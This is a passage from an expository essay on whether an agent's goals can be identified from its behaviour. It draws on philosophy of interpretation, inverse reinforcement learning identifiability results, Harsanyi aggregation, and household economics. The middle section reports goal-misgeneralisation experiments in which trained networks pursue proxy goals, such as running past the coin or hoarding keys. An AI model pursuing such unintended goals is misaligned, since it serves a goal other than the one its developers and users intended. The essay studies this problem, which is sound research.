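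The gathering robot could be a case where nothing decides between the tied goals. Suppose that on some trips it leaves an apple behind, and on others it spills a litre of water. Someone who thinks it wants apples will call leaving the apple a mistake and the spill irrelevant, and someone who thinks it wants water will say the opposite. They agree about everything the robot does, but they would change different things to repair it.

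Davidson accepts a similar case. He often calls things green that other people call blue. He may be wrong about their colour, or he may use the two words a little differently. An interpreter can make either explanation work by adjusting the other beliefs and meanings attributed to him, and Davidson doubts that anything settles which is right. Many of his statements about colour are false on the first explanation and true on the second, so the two differ by much more than a change of scale. Observers of a robot that collects tomatoes along with apples face the same choice. The robot may want apples and mistake tomatoes for them, or it may want round red things.

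Even when nothing decides between the tied goals, many facts remain. George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes Davidson's remark that once we give up the myth of meanings, we can ask what is invariant. Whether its goal is apples or water, the robot is strongly goal-directed, does better when it gathers more of both, and does badly when it comes home empty, so an observer can report all of this without choosing between the two goals.

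### What could break the tie

Realists about goals think that further constraints can pick out the right one. The philosopher David Lewis defended a strong version of this view in 1974. He wrote that if someone proved that two very different interpretations both fit every known constraint perfectly, that would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He allowed that ties could arise when no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises do about equally well. Near ties in agents that make mistakes are probably of this kind.

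One of Lewis's constraints is that a person's beliefs and desires should make sense given that person's experience and circumstances. If the robot's owner presses cider and has no use for water, apples make more sense as its goal. To apply this constraint to a robot, we need to decide which facts about its history count, such as its designer's intentions or the rewards used in training. We also have to accept that two robots with the same policy, and so the same goal scores, could have different goals because their histories differ.

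Lewis later added that some properties are more natural than others, and that interpreters should prefer to attribute desires for natural things. This rules out goals such as "apples until 2040 and gravel afterwards", which would fit any record of apple-gathering that ends before 2040. Description length already penalises such goals in most programming languages, and an objective ranking of properties would also help to settle which language to use. But the ranking might favour water over apples because water has a simple chemical definition and apples don't, although chemistry has nothing to do with why the robot goes where it does.

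A more direct way to decide between the goals is to look inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as structures in the brain. On this view, an engineer who found a stored instruction to maximise apples, and nothing similar for water, would have shown that the system's goal was to maximise apples.

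Dennett thinks a visible pattern can exist without a matching structure underneath. He made pictures with black bars similar to those in his first example, but by a different process. A program scattered dots around five positions, then repeatedly chose a strip of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This gradually produced fairly sharp edges that weren't specified in the program's instructions. A close look at the edges can reveal which process made a picture, but Dennett thinks it may still be reasonable to describe both kinds of picture as showing bars. Similarly, thousands of small habits might make a robot act as though it wanted apples, even with no apple goal stored anywhere.

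He gives a similar answer about Ella. Someone who examined her brain just before she acted would surely find evidence for Brown's prediction, but would no longer be describing her in terms of beliefs and desires. Brown and Jones had both agreed to ignore such details in exchange for a simpler account. His answer explains why both accounts remain useful, but it is less convincing as proof that the brain contains no relevant fact, especially if the same brain structure would also predict many of Ella's other choices.

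For an AI system, the engineer also needs a way to recognise a desire inside a network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a procedure in which researchers write down the typical roles of beliefs, desires and intentions, then classify an internal state by the role it fills. The paper argues that in standard cases this procedure is undermined by doubts about whether the results of interpretability tools reflect how the model normally operates. As the title suggests, researchers then need evidence from behaviour as well. An internal state that became active near apples wouldn't break the tie, since the robot could be using apples as a sign of water.

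### Interpretationism about AI systems

Some philosophers now apply these ideas to chatbots. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether language models merely pass on human writing, as a library does, or have beliefs and desires of their own. The first view has difficulty when a model seems to refer to something new, since its words can't simply inherit their reference from human text, whereas beliefs and desires would explain such cases.

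Lederman and Mahowald discuss *interpretationism*, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The theory doesn't require any particular structure inside the system. They stress that it also doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, and that very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires by this standard.

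The verdict on near ties depends largely on what "well explained" means. Suppose a chatbot's advice is both useful and pleasing, so "help the user" and "please the user" explain its answers almost equally well. If a good explanation is enough, the chatbot has both desires. If only the best explanation counts, a one-bit lead would give it one desire and not the other, and an exact tie would leave undecided which desire it has. An interpretationist who wants to say that nothing decides between tied goals therefore needs a rule for ties, and the basic definition doesn't supply one.

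Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises doubts about whether chatbots have goals stable enough to tie. They look at both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that the question for an interpretationist is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. If small changes in a prompt's wording made a chatbot switch between helping and flattering, both goals might explain its answers poorly, and a near tie between them would then be weak evidence for either.

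In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) deliberately takes the approach most generous to language models. He asks which beliefs and desires could be their reasons for replying, and finds only a limited range. If he is right, an observer comparing "help the user" with "please the user" may have left out a simpler goal, such as giving a suitable reply, that explains the answers better than either.

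### Goals that depend on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices the observer has to make first. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. The observer's choices about how to apply these four conditions make up a *reference frame*.

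Their argument about goals starts from the familiar problem of empty explanations, such as the zero reward. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to want 20°, and a rock can be said to want to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals, an observer needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary, so they conclude that whether something has a meaningful goal depends on the frame. On this account, the goal score is part of a frame, and "apples lead by one bit" is true only relative to that frame.

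The choice of boundary can also create or remove a tie. Suppose the robot unloads into a storehouse whose water tank leaks and is empty by evening. If the boundary goes around the robot alone, apples and water score 150 and 149. If it goes around the robot and the storehouse together, and the goals concern what the system holds in the evening, water scores 5 − 31 = −26, because a policy of doing nothing, at about 5 bits, leaves just as much water in the tank. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection to their point about boundaries that the robot with the storehouse is a different system, and argue that the other three conditions depend on the frame as well.

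There can be a definite answer about which of two goals an agent has even if that answer depends on a frame. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but either choice gives a definite answer. The tie would remain undecided only if two equally good frames favoured different goals, or if the best frame ranked the goals equally. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. One principle they suggest, drawn from Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains. That could settle some ties, but not one like Ella's, where the rival accounts predict equally well.

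## Whether the tie survives in new environments

If wanting apples and wanting water lead to different actions somewhere, we can test the explanations by putting the robot there. Suppose its owner finds a valley with apples only on the eastern hill and water only on the western one, and sends the robot out from the middle 100 times, 50 by day and 50 by night. The table shows how many trips to the apples each explanation predicts.

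| Explanation | By day, out of 50 | By night, out of 50 | After the owner adds one more apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, apples | nearly 50 | nearly 50 | no change |
| One goal that values both hills equally | about 25 | about 25 | nearly 50 each |
| Incomplete preferences | about 25 | about 25 | no change |
| Two modules controlled by a light sensor | 50 | 0 | no change |

The last column is the small-improvement test. The view that nothing decides between the goals yields no prediction about these trips, because it covers only ties that remain after them.

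A few trips can be enough to break the tie. If, as before, each utility function gives a probability of 0.8 to the option it favours, each trip to the apples adds two bits to the apple function's lead. Five in a row would widen a one-bit lead to 11 bits, or odds of about 2,000 to 1. The odds were still 2 to 1 after 80 choices when the apples and water lay together.

### The coin at the end of the level

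*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of this kind on neural networks that play simple video games. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore described success equally well. They then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see the coin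 would have, so the coin may still have influenced it slightly.

This result left another tie, because the network's goal might have been either to go right or to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the network went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. However, the network's *critic*, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic helps train the part that chooses actions but doesn't choose any itself, so "go right" describes the policy better.

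In a second game, a network learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape, although the training gave no reason to prefer either.

A little variety in training can prevent the problem. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the network was much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the network go for coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent also learned to pursue the coin when it kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, even though it received no information about rewards there.

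### Keys and chests

In another game, the player collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it had collected. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the network came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

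*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to compare a goal that rewards only chests with one that also rewards keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, since a player who also values keys collects them a little too early but still opens the chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, that player makes long detours to collect keys. So some environments distinguish two goals more clearly than others, and an observer may need many games of the first kind to notice a difference that is obvious in one game of the second.

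CoinRun fits the measurement view fairly well, because two goals that tied in training called for different behavior in new environments, and the agent pursued one of them nearly everywhere. The maze network discussed earlier fits the shard view better, since its choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on distance. None of these experiments included a small-improvement test, so they provide little evidence about incomplete preferences.

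### Skills and beliefs

A robot that wanders around the valley and reaches neither hill may still want to reach one of them but be lost. Langosco and colleagues tested whether a measure of agency could distinguish a lost agent from one with the wrong goal. They generated paths on a grid and compared how well two models predicted them, one of an agent heading for some goal and one of a device following fixed reactions. The probability that a path came from an agent was over 99.9% when it led reliably to the wrong square and about 7% when it was mostly random.

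False beliefs are harder to rule out. A robot that wants water will go to the eastern hill if its map wrongly shows water there. *Math for AI safety* points out that nobody can recover both a goal and a model of the world from behaviour without further assumptions. It also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt for cases where the observer already knows the goal. If the agent does well under enough changes to its environment, its responses reveal how it thinks the environment works. An observer who wants to learn the goal has to make assumptions about the agent's beliefs instead, and can support them by, for example, letting the robot see both hills before it chooses.

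### Choosing the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how many environments an observer needs to tell apart goals that tie in a single environment. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or also a little about square y. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x.

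If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a short series of experiments can measure how much the agent values each place. The experimenter first pairs up the places and lets the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates for its favourite. With 1,000 places, ten rounds find the best and ten more find the worst. The agent then chooses between staying at each remaining place and a gamble between the best and the worst. The first gamble offers a 50% chance of the best. If the agent prefers the gamble, the next one offers 25%, and otherwise 75%. Seven rounds of this, run for all the places at once, fix every value to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 27 experiments. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places divided by the permitted error.

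The result requires an agent that acts optimally in every environment and a reward that depends only on where the agent is. Even then, the observer can't determine the reward's scale or starting point, or rule out that the agent values every place equally.

The procedure also assumes there is a reward to find. Any series of answers to the gambles is consistent with some value, so a robot that doesn't rank water against a middling chance of apples would still appear to have an exact value for water. The experimenter could detect this by repeating the procedure, because the second value would probably be different.

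Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on its worst square, on average. They did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

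*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to noisy agents and a fixed list of environments. Its program first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one estimated to be most informative. With 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that cycled through the mazes did with 100. This version often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. Random movement in such a maze shows that the agent values all the squares it can reach equally.

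Villin and colleagues also prove that when someone uses the inferred reward in an environment outside the list, more demonstrations reduce only part of the error. The rest comes from differences in reward that don't show up in any environment on the list.

Data from other agents can sometimes fill gaps in the record. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools data from agents with different rewards in the same environment. The method assumes that a few shared factors explain most of the differences between those rewards. Each agent can then miss some states, as long as others visit them.

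### Patience as a test

A single environment leaves a lot open even when the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much for noisy agents of the kind described earlier. For any policy π that sometimes takes every action, and any function v that says how good it is to be in each state, exactly one reward function fits both:

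$$f(s,a) \;=\; \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) \;+\; v(s) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here λ is the amount of noise, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability of each next state. With 100 states and five actions, the reward has 500 numbers. The policy provides only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of v, which the observer can choose freely.

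The difficulty is that a choice depends on both the immediate reward and what comes later. Suppose a robot can take an apple now or walk to a spring and collect water one step later, after which the task ends. Walking earns nothing, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. If the robot picks each option half the time, the apple is worth 0.9 times as much as the water, so their values could be 0.9 and 1, or 3.6 and 4.

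A second robot has the same reward but less patience, with a γ of 0.5, and picks the apple 83% of the time. For this robot, the apple is worth about 1.6 more than the delayed water. If w is the value of the water, 0.9w − 0.5w = 1.6, so the water is worth 4 and the apple 3.6. An observer who can't find a less patient robot could instead use a spring that is dry four times in nine, which lowers the water's expected value by the same amount.

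Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents differ in patience or environment, and the difference is large enough in a precise sense, at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. Possibly none does. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 equations and 200 unknowns, so the two policies can easily be incompatible with any single reward. This could happen if someone observed the two-module robot in one environment by day and in another by night, and ignored the light.

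*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that two rewards can produce the same behaviour under one method of discounting and different behaviour under another.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact test for whether two environments differ enough. The environments differ enough if the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns, which leaves only the constant undetermined. All 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states passed, with 35 independent equations for 36 unknowns.

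Such success is less likely when part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward in that case. The robot's reward might be higher when it rains, but since the robot can't make it rain, this never affects its choices.

An observer can often predict behaviour without identifying the reward. In a simulation with changing winds, Rolland and colleagues couldn't recover the true reward however many agents they observed. But after four agents under different winds, observing more added no information about the reward, and any reward that fitted those four gave the right policy under new winds. By their criterion, an observer can safely predict behaviour in a new environment if watching an agent there would reveal nothing new about the reward.

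### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown in a single environment, even with unlimited data of a given kind. The table summarises some of their results.

| What the observer sees | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| The paths of an optimal agent | The same, and much of the reward in places the agent doesn't visit |
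| How often a noisy agent takes each action in every state | Potential shaping, and how an average reward divides among random outcomes |
| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | Scale, some potential shaping, and rewards the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons between any two pieces of history | Only the rewards for impossible events |

Skalse and colleagues prove that dividing an average reward wrongly among random outcomes can ruin predictions in a new environment. In the earlier lever example, the apple and the pear were equally likely and the average reward was 5. That average fits rewards of 5 for each fruit, but also 480 for the apple and −470 for the pear, or −520 for the apple and 530 for the pear. On a second lever, which gives an apple 60% of the time and a pear otherwise, these three pairs give averages of 5, 100 and −100. A preference for short descriptions would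 count against the extreme values, and watching the robot at the second lever would test them directly. The problem arises only if the reward can depend on where an action happens to lead.

Software can hide this ambiguity by returning only one answer. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the econirl software documentation, warns that many methods fit behaviour well but fewer identify the reward. For example, IQ-Learn uses a penalty term to choose among rewards that fit equally well, so its answer partly reflects the penalty.

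### Ties that no test can break

A full policy already includes what the robot would do in the valley, so an observer who knows the policy would learn nothing by taking the robot there. Training had likewise fixed what the CoinRun network would do when the coin moved, and the test only revealed this. The tie between "get the coin" and "go right" was *observational*, meaning that it held for the behaviour people had seen. A *whole-policy* tie remains even when the observer knows what the system would do everywhere.

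Even when the observer knows the full policy, a goal score can hide a clear preference because it averages over environments. Suppose that apples and water are nearly always together, and that the robot always chooses apples in the rare valleys where they aren't. The robot collects slightly less water than it could, so a slightly simpler policy, of perhaps 178 bits, collects as much. Water scores 178 − 31 = 147, only three bits behind apples at 150. If the observer recalculates the scores for those valleys alone, standing still collects as much water as the robot does. That policy takes about 5 bits, so water scores 5 − 31 = −26. Apples still score close to 150 if reaching them takes all the robot's skill. The observer can therefore break the tie without a new test by giving more weight to environments where the goals conflict.

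Other ties remain when the policy already specifies the pattern of choices, as when the robot chooses apples by day and water by night or tosses a coin each time. More trips will only confirm that pattern, which the observer still has to explain.

In other cases the two goals never require different actions from the agent. The agent with two buttons and a lamp, for example, always presses left whether it values k greens at 1 − 2⁻ᵏ or at 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. An experimenter might rewire the buttons to offer a gamble on which the two functions favor different choices. The agent would still press left, because its policy is to press left whatever has happened. Retraining it for the new buttons might change its choice, but would also change its policy.

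Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the agent finds the best policy for each new environment, which requires knowing how that environment works. Such an agent's full policy includes its response to a description of the rewired buttons. If an observer hadn't yet tried that description, the tie between the two functions would be observational, and the experiment could break it.

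## Whether behaviour can distinguish a coalition from a single agent

The two-module robot was easy to recognise because a light sensor switched control from one module to the other. If a controller instead added the modules' ratings, there would be no switching to observe, and a theorem about groups of people implies that the robot's choices would show no sign of the separate modules.

### Harsanyi's theorem

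The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that a group's utility function should be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The theorem behind this, as Mongin explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), assumes that the members and the group all rank gambles by expected utility. It also needs a condition that ties the group's ranking to the members'. A weak version is enough: if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that

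$$U_{\text{group}} \;=\; c + \sum_i w_i\,U_i$$

where c is a constant and wᵢ is the weight of member i.

A small case shows where the sum comes from. Suppose the apple member's utility is 1 if the robot gets an apple and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the water member and water. One gamble is a coin toss between an apple alone and water alone, and another is a coin toss between both and nothing. Each member's expected utility is 0.5 in either gamble, so both members are indifferent and the group must be too. The group's utilities for "apple" and "water" therefore add up to the same total as its utilities for "both" and "nothing". If "nothing" is worth 0, "apple" 2 and "water" 1, then "both" is worth exactly 3, with no bonus for serving both members at once.

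The weak condition allows negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a group in which everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, whose wishes the group may oppose. Weights are positive if the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and none opposes.

Philosophers still argue about whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that the utility numbers may have no connection with well-being. But that dispute is about ethics and doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict choices.

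The theorem implies that if the members share the same beliefs and the weights never change, the coalition chooses exactly as a single agent would whose utility function is the weighted sum. With a weight of 2 for apples and 1 for water, the coalition will give up one litre of water for an apple but not three. A single agent that values an apple at 2 and a litre at 1 does the same. Their policies agree in every situation, including any that an experimenter might set up, so no test of their choices can distinguish them.

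The observer couldn't work out who the members were, either. Suppose one member values only apples, another values apples and litres equally, and both have a weight of 1. Their utilities also add up to 2 for an apple and 1 for a litre. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) reports the same problem with real households. When a couple acts as a single decision maker, its purchases don't usually reveal what each partner wants.

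### A robot that divides its effort

An observer can at least find out whether a robot trades one goal off against another. Suppose apples and water lie on different hills, and a robot with a 180-bit policy plans its routes to serve both goals, collecting 60 apples and 60 litres of water in a season. A simpler 90-bit policy that visits only the apple hill can also collect 60 apples, and another 90-bit policy collects 60 litres of water and no apples. The single goals then score 90 − 30 = 60 for apples and 90 − 31 = 59 for water.

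A third candidate is the weighted sum of apples and water. Describing it takes 67 bits: 30 for apples, 31 for water, and 6 for the exchange rate and the instruction to add. If an apple counts as much as a litre of water, the robot's total is 120, while each of the simpler robots totals only 60. If no policy shorter than 180 bits reaches 120, the sum scores 180 − 67 = 113.

| Utility function | Its length in bits | Score when apples and water lie together | Score when the robot divides its effort |
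|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 30 | 180 − 30 = 150 | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| Water | 31 | 180 − 31 = 149 | 90 − 31 = 59 |
| Weighted sum | 67 | 180 − 67 = 113 | 180 − 67 = 113 |

When apples and water lie together, a goal that sums the two takes 37 more bits to describe than "apples" alone and explains the robot's behaviour no better, so it ranks last. When the robot divides its effort between them, the summed goal leads by 53 bits, or odds of about nine quadrillion to one. An observer who had tested only the two single goals would have found them nearly tied, with both explaining the behaviour poorly.

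The sum explains the robot's behaviour best, which is strong evidence that the robot values both things at a steady rate of exchange. This is not evidence about whether the robot has two parts, because the sum is still one utility function. Several agents acting as one, as Kosoy suggests, would produce this result, and so would a single agent.

### Members who disagree about the facts

A coalition is easier to detect when the weights on its members' goals change over time. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that these weights should change if the members have different beliefs. The paper considers a machine that acts for several people or organisations, but the same mathematics would apply to modules inside one robot.

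In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer this second plan, which amounts to a bet on its colour.

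No fixed weights produce the bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth 30r, giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and halving it is worth 20. Bob gets everything if r is below one third, they share if r is between one third and two thirds, and Alice gets everything if r is above two thirds. None of these values depends on the colour. At exactly one third, the robot could use the colour to choose between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice would never get more than half.

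Critch and Russell prove that a policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another, only if the weights follow a particular rule. Each member starts with some weight wᵢ. After a series of observations, the weight becomes proportional to

$$w_i \times P_i(\text{observations})$$

where Pᵢ is the probability that member i gave to those observations in advance. The robot must also use each member's own beliefs when it works out how well an action serves that member. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake.

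The effect can build up over time. Suppose the apple member of a coalition expects rain on 60% of days and the water member expects it on 40%. Each wet day multiplies the apple member's relative weight by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. If the weights start equal, after six wet days and one dry day the apple member has 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times the water member's weight. A robot that would swap one litre of water for an apple at the start of the week would give up seven litres for an apple by the end, even if rain did not affect the supply of either.

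An observer could notice this, because a robot whose goal concerned only the apples and water it brought home would have no reason to change its exchange rate after rain that didn't affect either. When the members share beliefs, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same amount, so the ratio between the weights never changes and Harsanyi's formula applies again.

But a single agent with unusual beliefs would make the same choices, and Critch and Russell construct one in their proof. In the cake example, such an agent would believe that a hidden coin toss has put it in one of two worlds. In the first, only Alice's cake matters and 90% of cakes are red, while in the second, only Bob's matters and 90% are green. When this agent sees a red cake, it becomes 90% sure that it is in Alice's world. Giving her the whole cake is now worth 27, halving it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob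 is worth 3. The agent therefore settles the bet just as the coalition would, although it has one set of beliefs and one utility function.

Description length doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts, because both have to specify the same two utility functions and the same two sets of beliefs. An observer may have good reasons to find the coalition more natural, especially if Alice and Bob are standing next to the robot, but those reasons don't come from the robot's behaviour.

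The theorem also assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they keep to the plan. Real members might persuade each other, which would stop the weights moving. They might also break the agreement after losing a bet, as Ngo suspects subagents would. In either case, the observer would learn less from the weather than the formula implies.

### Members who disagree about the future

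Pitis finds that the weights can also shift when members agree about the facts but discount the future at different rates. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The play objective has a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow counts half as much as play today. The work objective has a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its values under the two objectives.

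| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates tomorrow with the same weights, it plays again. It keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no way of combining the objectives can prevent this if the combined agent must have a *Markovian* reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. He requires the agent to rank gambles by expected utility, to be indifferent whenever both objectives are, and to have the same preferences today about tomorrow's actions as it will have tomorrow. A Markovian reward cannot meet all three requirements when objectives can have different discount factors.

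The proof uses pairs of plans that differ for only one objective. If two plans are equally good for play, the combined preference depends on work alone, so the combined agent must discount at 0.9. If they are equally good for work, the same reasoning means it must discount at 0.5, and one agent with fixed weights can't do both.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the first day both weights are 1, so play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, and the agent plays. On the second day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is now worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works. It keeps working because the weight of play continues to fall faster than the weight of work.

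Suppose an agent faces the same choice every day, but acts one way on the first day and another way on every day after that. A Markovian reward gives it no reason to switch, since only its own history has changed. An observer who sees the switch can therefore rule out a single agent maximising a Markovian reward.

Other rules for the weights produce different behaviour. Pitis dislikes letting the initial preferences control the whole future, and considers periodically resetting the weights to their starting values.

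| When the weights return to 1 and 1 | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Every day | Plays every day |
| Every ten days | Plays one day in ten |
| Never | Plays once, then works for good |

The procrastinator, in the first row, has exactly the same policy as an agent that cares only about play. Its work objective starts each day with half the influence but never affects a choice. An observer would have to offer other choices, such as a larger reward for work, to detect it. A coalition whose members badly disagree may therefore look simpler from outside than one whose members have resolved their disagreements.

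The other two rows rule out less than they seem to. Pitis shows that if the agent remembers one extra number for each objective, its reward becomes Markovian again, because those numbers contain all the history that the weights depend on. Kosoy's measure works without the extra numbers because it scores utility functions over whole histories. One such function is "0.5 for each day of play, halved for every day of delay, plus 0.3 for each day of work, cut by a tenth for every day of delay". By that measure, the agent that plays once and then works has a single goal.

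### What a single shopper must do

Economists have tested for coalitions in households where they already knew the number of members, using couples and people who live alone. The test examines how purchases respond to prices.

Suppose a household buys ten loaves of bread a week and the price of a loaf rises by 10 cents. The household is now poorer, because its usual basket costs a dollar more. To separate this loss from the change in relative prices, economists ask what the household would buy if someone also gave it the extra dollar. Say that the price rise alone would cut its milk by 0.1 litres, and that the extra dollar would add 0.3 litres. The *compensated* response of milk to the price of bread is then an increase of 0.2 litres. A table of such responses, with a row for each good and a column for each price, is called a *Slutsky matrix*. Its entries are

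$$s_{ij} \;=\; \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j} + q_j\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x}$$

where qᵢ is the quantity of good i, pⱼ is the price of good j and x is total spending. The first term is the response to the price alone, and the second adds back the lost purchasing power.

For anyone who maximises one utility function within a budget, this matrix is symmetric. If a 10-cent rise in the price of bread makes a compensated shopper buy 0.2 litres more milk, then a 10-cent rise in the price of milk, also compensated, must make them buy 0.2 more loaves of bread. This symmetry is far from obvious, and no shopper produces it on purpose.

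The symmetry follows from the least the shopper must spend to reach a given level of utility. When the price of bread rises by a cent, this cost rises by one cent for each loaf. The number of loaves is therefore the rate at which the cost changes with the price of bread, and the number of litres is the rate at which it changes with the price of milk. Differentiating the cost by the price of bread and then by the price of milk gives the response of bread to the price of milk, and differentiating in the opposite order gives the response of milk to the price of bread. The order makes no difference, so the two responses are equal.

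### What two shoppers may do

In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) model a household in which two people share the budget. They assume only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other use of the money would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. The household then acts as though it maximised μUₐ + U_b, where μ is the weight of partner a relative to partner b. This weight may depend on prices and incomes; higher rents, for example, might reduce the weight of the partner who would find it harder to live alone.

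If μ stayed fixed, the couple would be a coalition of Harsanyi's kind and its matrix would be symmetric. When μ moves, Browning and colleagues show that each entry gains a second part:

$$s_{ij} \;=\; \sigma_{ij} + a_i\,v_j$$

The numbers σᵢⱼ form the symmetric matrix the couple would have if the weight were fixed. The number vⱼ measures how far a compensated rise in the price of good j shifts the weight, and aᵢ measures how much a shift in the weight changes purchases of good i.

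In this invented example, a shift of power towards partner a raises purchases of wine by 2 and lowers purchases of milk and bread by 1 each. A compensated rise in the price of wine shifts power towards a by 1, a rise for milk shifts it by 2, and a rise for bread shifts it by −3. Each cell gives the symmetric part, the effect of the power shift, and their total.

| Response of | To the price of wine | To the price of milk | To the price of bread |
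|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | −8 + 2 = −6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Milk | 5 − 1 = 4 | −9 − 2 = −11 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Bread | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | −7 + 3 = −4 |

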